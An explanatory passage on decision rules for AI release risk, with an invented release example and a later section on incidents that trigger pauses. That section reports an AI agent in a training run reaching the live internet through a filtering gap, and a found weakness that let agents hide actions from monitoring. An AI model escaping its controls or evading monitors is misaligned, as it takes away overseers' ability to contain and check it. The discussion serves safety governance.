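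Both methods depend heavily on expert judgement. Most current models also assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and nobody has the data to check them all. These weaknesses are a good reason not to let a single estimate decide a release, but a weaker reason to leave out likelihood, because a capability threshold also depends on assumptions about attackers and defences, even if nobody writes them down.

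### Three decision rules

Even with reliable estimates, a company needs a rule for choosing between options. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors put "safety first" by choosing the portfolio with the lowest probability of a return at or below some disaster level d. If they know only each portfolio's mean return m and standard deviation σ, and m is above d, they can minimise an upper bound on that probability, σ²/(m − d)². An AI company applying the same rule would minimise P(L ≥ t). It could instead cap that probability and choose the most beneficial option that meets the cap, or minimise the expected loss E[L].

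Suppose a company can release a medical AI model in three ways. It can give the full model only to vetted laboratories, release a version without advanced biology to everyone, or release the full model to everyone. The numbers below are invented, and the severity threshold is 50 deaths.

| Option | Lives saved per year | Chance of disaster per year | Deaths in a disaster | Expected deaths per year |
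|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted laboratories | 100 | 1 in a million | 6 million | 6 |
| Biology removed | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| General release | 400 | 1 in 20,000 | 6 million | 300 |

Each rule leads to a different choice. Safety first favours the vetted-laboratories option, which has the lowest chance of disaster. With a cap of 1 in 10,000, the company chooses general release, which meets the cap and saves the most lives. Minimising expected loss leads to the version without biology, which exceeds the cap by a factor of ten but has by far the fewest expected deaths.

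The rules are sensitive to different mistakes. If a pandemic would kill 60,000 people instead of 6 million, the vetted option's expected deaths fall to 0.06, giving it the lowest expected loss. The answers under safety first and the cap don't change. If the severity threshold rises from 50 to 101 deaths, the version without biology can no longer cause a disaster, so it becomes the choice under safety first. The expected losses don't change. If new evidence puts the chance of disaster from general release at 1 in 9,000, general release fails the cap, and the company has to switch to the vetted laboratories and give up three quarters of the lives saved.

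Not releasing the model would carry no chance of disaster and no expected deaths, so it would rank above all three options under both the safety-first rule and the rule of minimising expected loss. To be usable for a beneficial technology, either rule must also count what people lose by going without it. Subtracting expected deaths from lives saved gives a net 94 lives saved for release to vetted laboratories, 199.9 for the version without biology and 100 for general release, so on this measure the company should release the version without biology.

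That subtraction is easy only because the example measures benefits in lives. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used data from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, to work out how much benefit should outweigh one expected death. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since much of the value of a scientific discovery goes to people who never pay the developer.

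Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with such high uncertainty. They mention robust decision making as an alternative, which tests each option across many plausible futures. In the example, if a pandemic might kill anywhere from 6,000 to 60 million people, the net result of general release ranges from about 400 lives saved to 2,600 lost. Release without advanced biology saves a net 199.9 lives across that whole range. A cautious company might well prefer the release without advanced biology even if it thought the smaller pandemics more likely.

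A frequency–severity limit can improve on the cap. Suppose the regulator allows 50 or more deaths once in 500 years, with a slope of −1. The limit for 100 deaths is then once in 1,000 years, which the version without biology just meets. For 6 million deaths it is once in 60 million years, and both versions of the full model fail. The rule excludes these two options, which could kill millions, even though its limit at 50 deaths is 20 times looser than the cap. This seems the best of these rules for a regulator who can roughly estimate severity but doesn't trust anyone to calculate an average. The regulator must still judge whether the worst accident would kill hundreds of people or millions.

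### Events that trigger a response without causing harm

A company can also act on an event that has harmed nobody. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes how an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions on September 20, 2026. The agent's task was to identify a person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. A gap in the network filtering let it reach the public internet, where it accessed a chatbot service.

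OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It did so because its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company said it had contained the incident, and that training resumed on October 1.

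A failed assumption can justify a pause because it changes the estimate of future risk. Suppose a company is 90% confident that a model will escape its controls only once in 10,000 runs, but sees a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it escape once in 100 runs. After one escape, the probability of the flaw rises to about 92%, and the expected number of escapes in the next 1,000 runs rises from about one to about nine. The company can calculate this without estimating how many people an escape might kill.

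OpenAI paused training in August for different reasons. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links the pause to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to early evidence that the unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" capability threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that company policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold. A capability threshold can prompt action before anything goes wrong, but an incident like September's can reveal a fault in the safeguards that capability tests would miss.

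The two kinds of trigger also work together. Under the monitoring rules that Help Net Security describes, when an alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers training and evaluations with tools for models at or above a certain level of capability. An escape might justify a repair if the model is weak, but stopping everything if the model can break into well-protected systems.

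Safety cases could supply a list of such triggers, because each assumption in a safety case describes an event that would undermine the argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the company doesn't yet claim the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

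A trigger works only if someone notices the event. The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Until a company has tested its monitoring against models that try to evade it, a month without alerts is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

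Frequent triggers can be expensive, and a company that has to stop work after every alert has a reason to define alerts narrowly or to look less carefully. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, not counting any delay. Outside testers can reduce the temptation to look less carefully if they are allowed to search for breaches themselves and report what they find. Someone still has to decide how long a pause should last, which depends on how likely another breach is and how much harm it could do.
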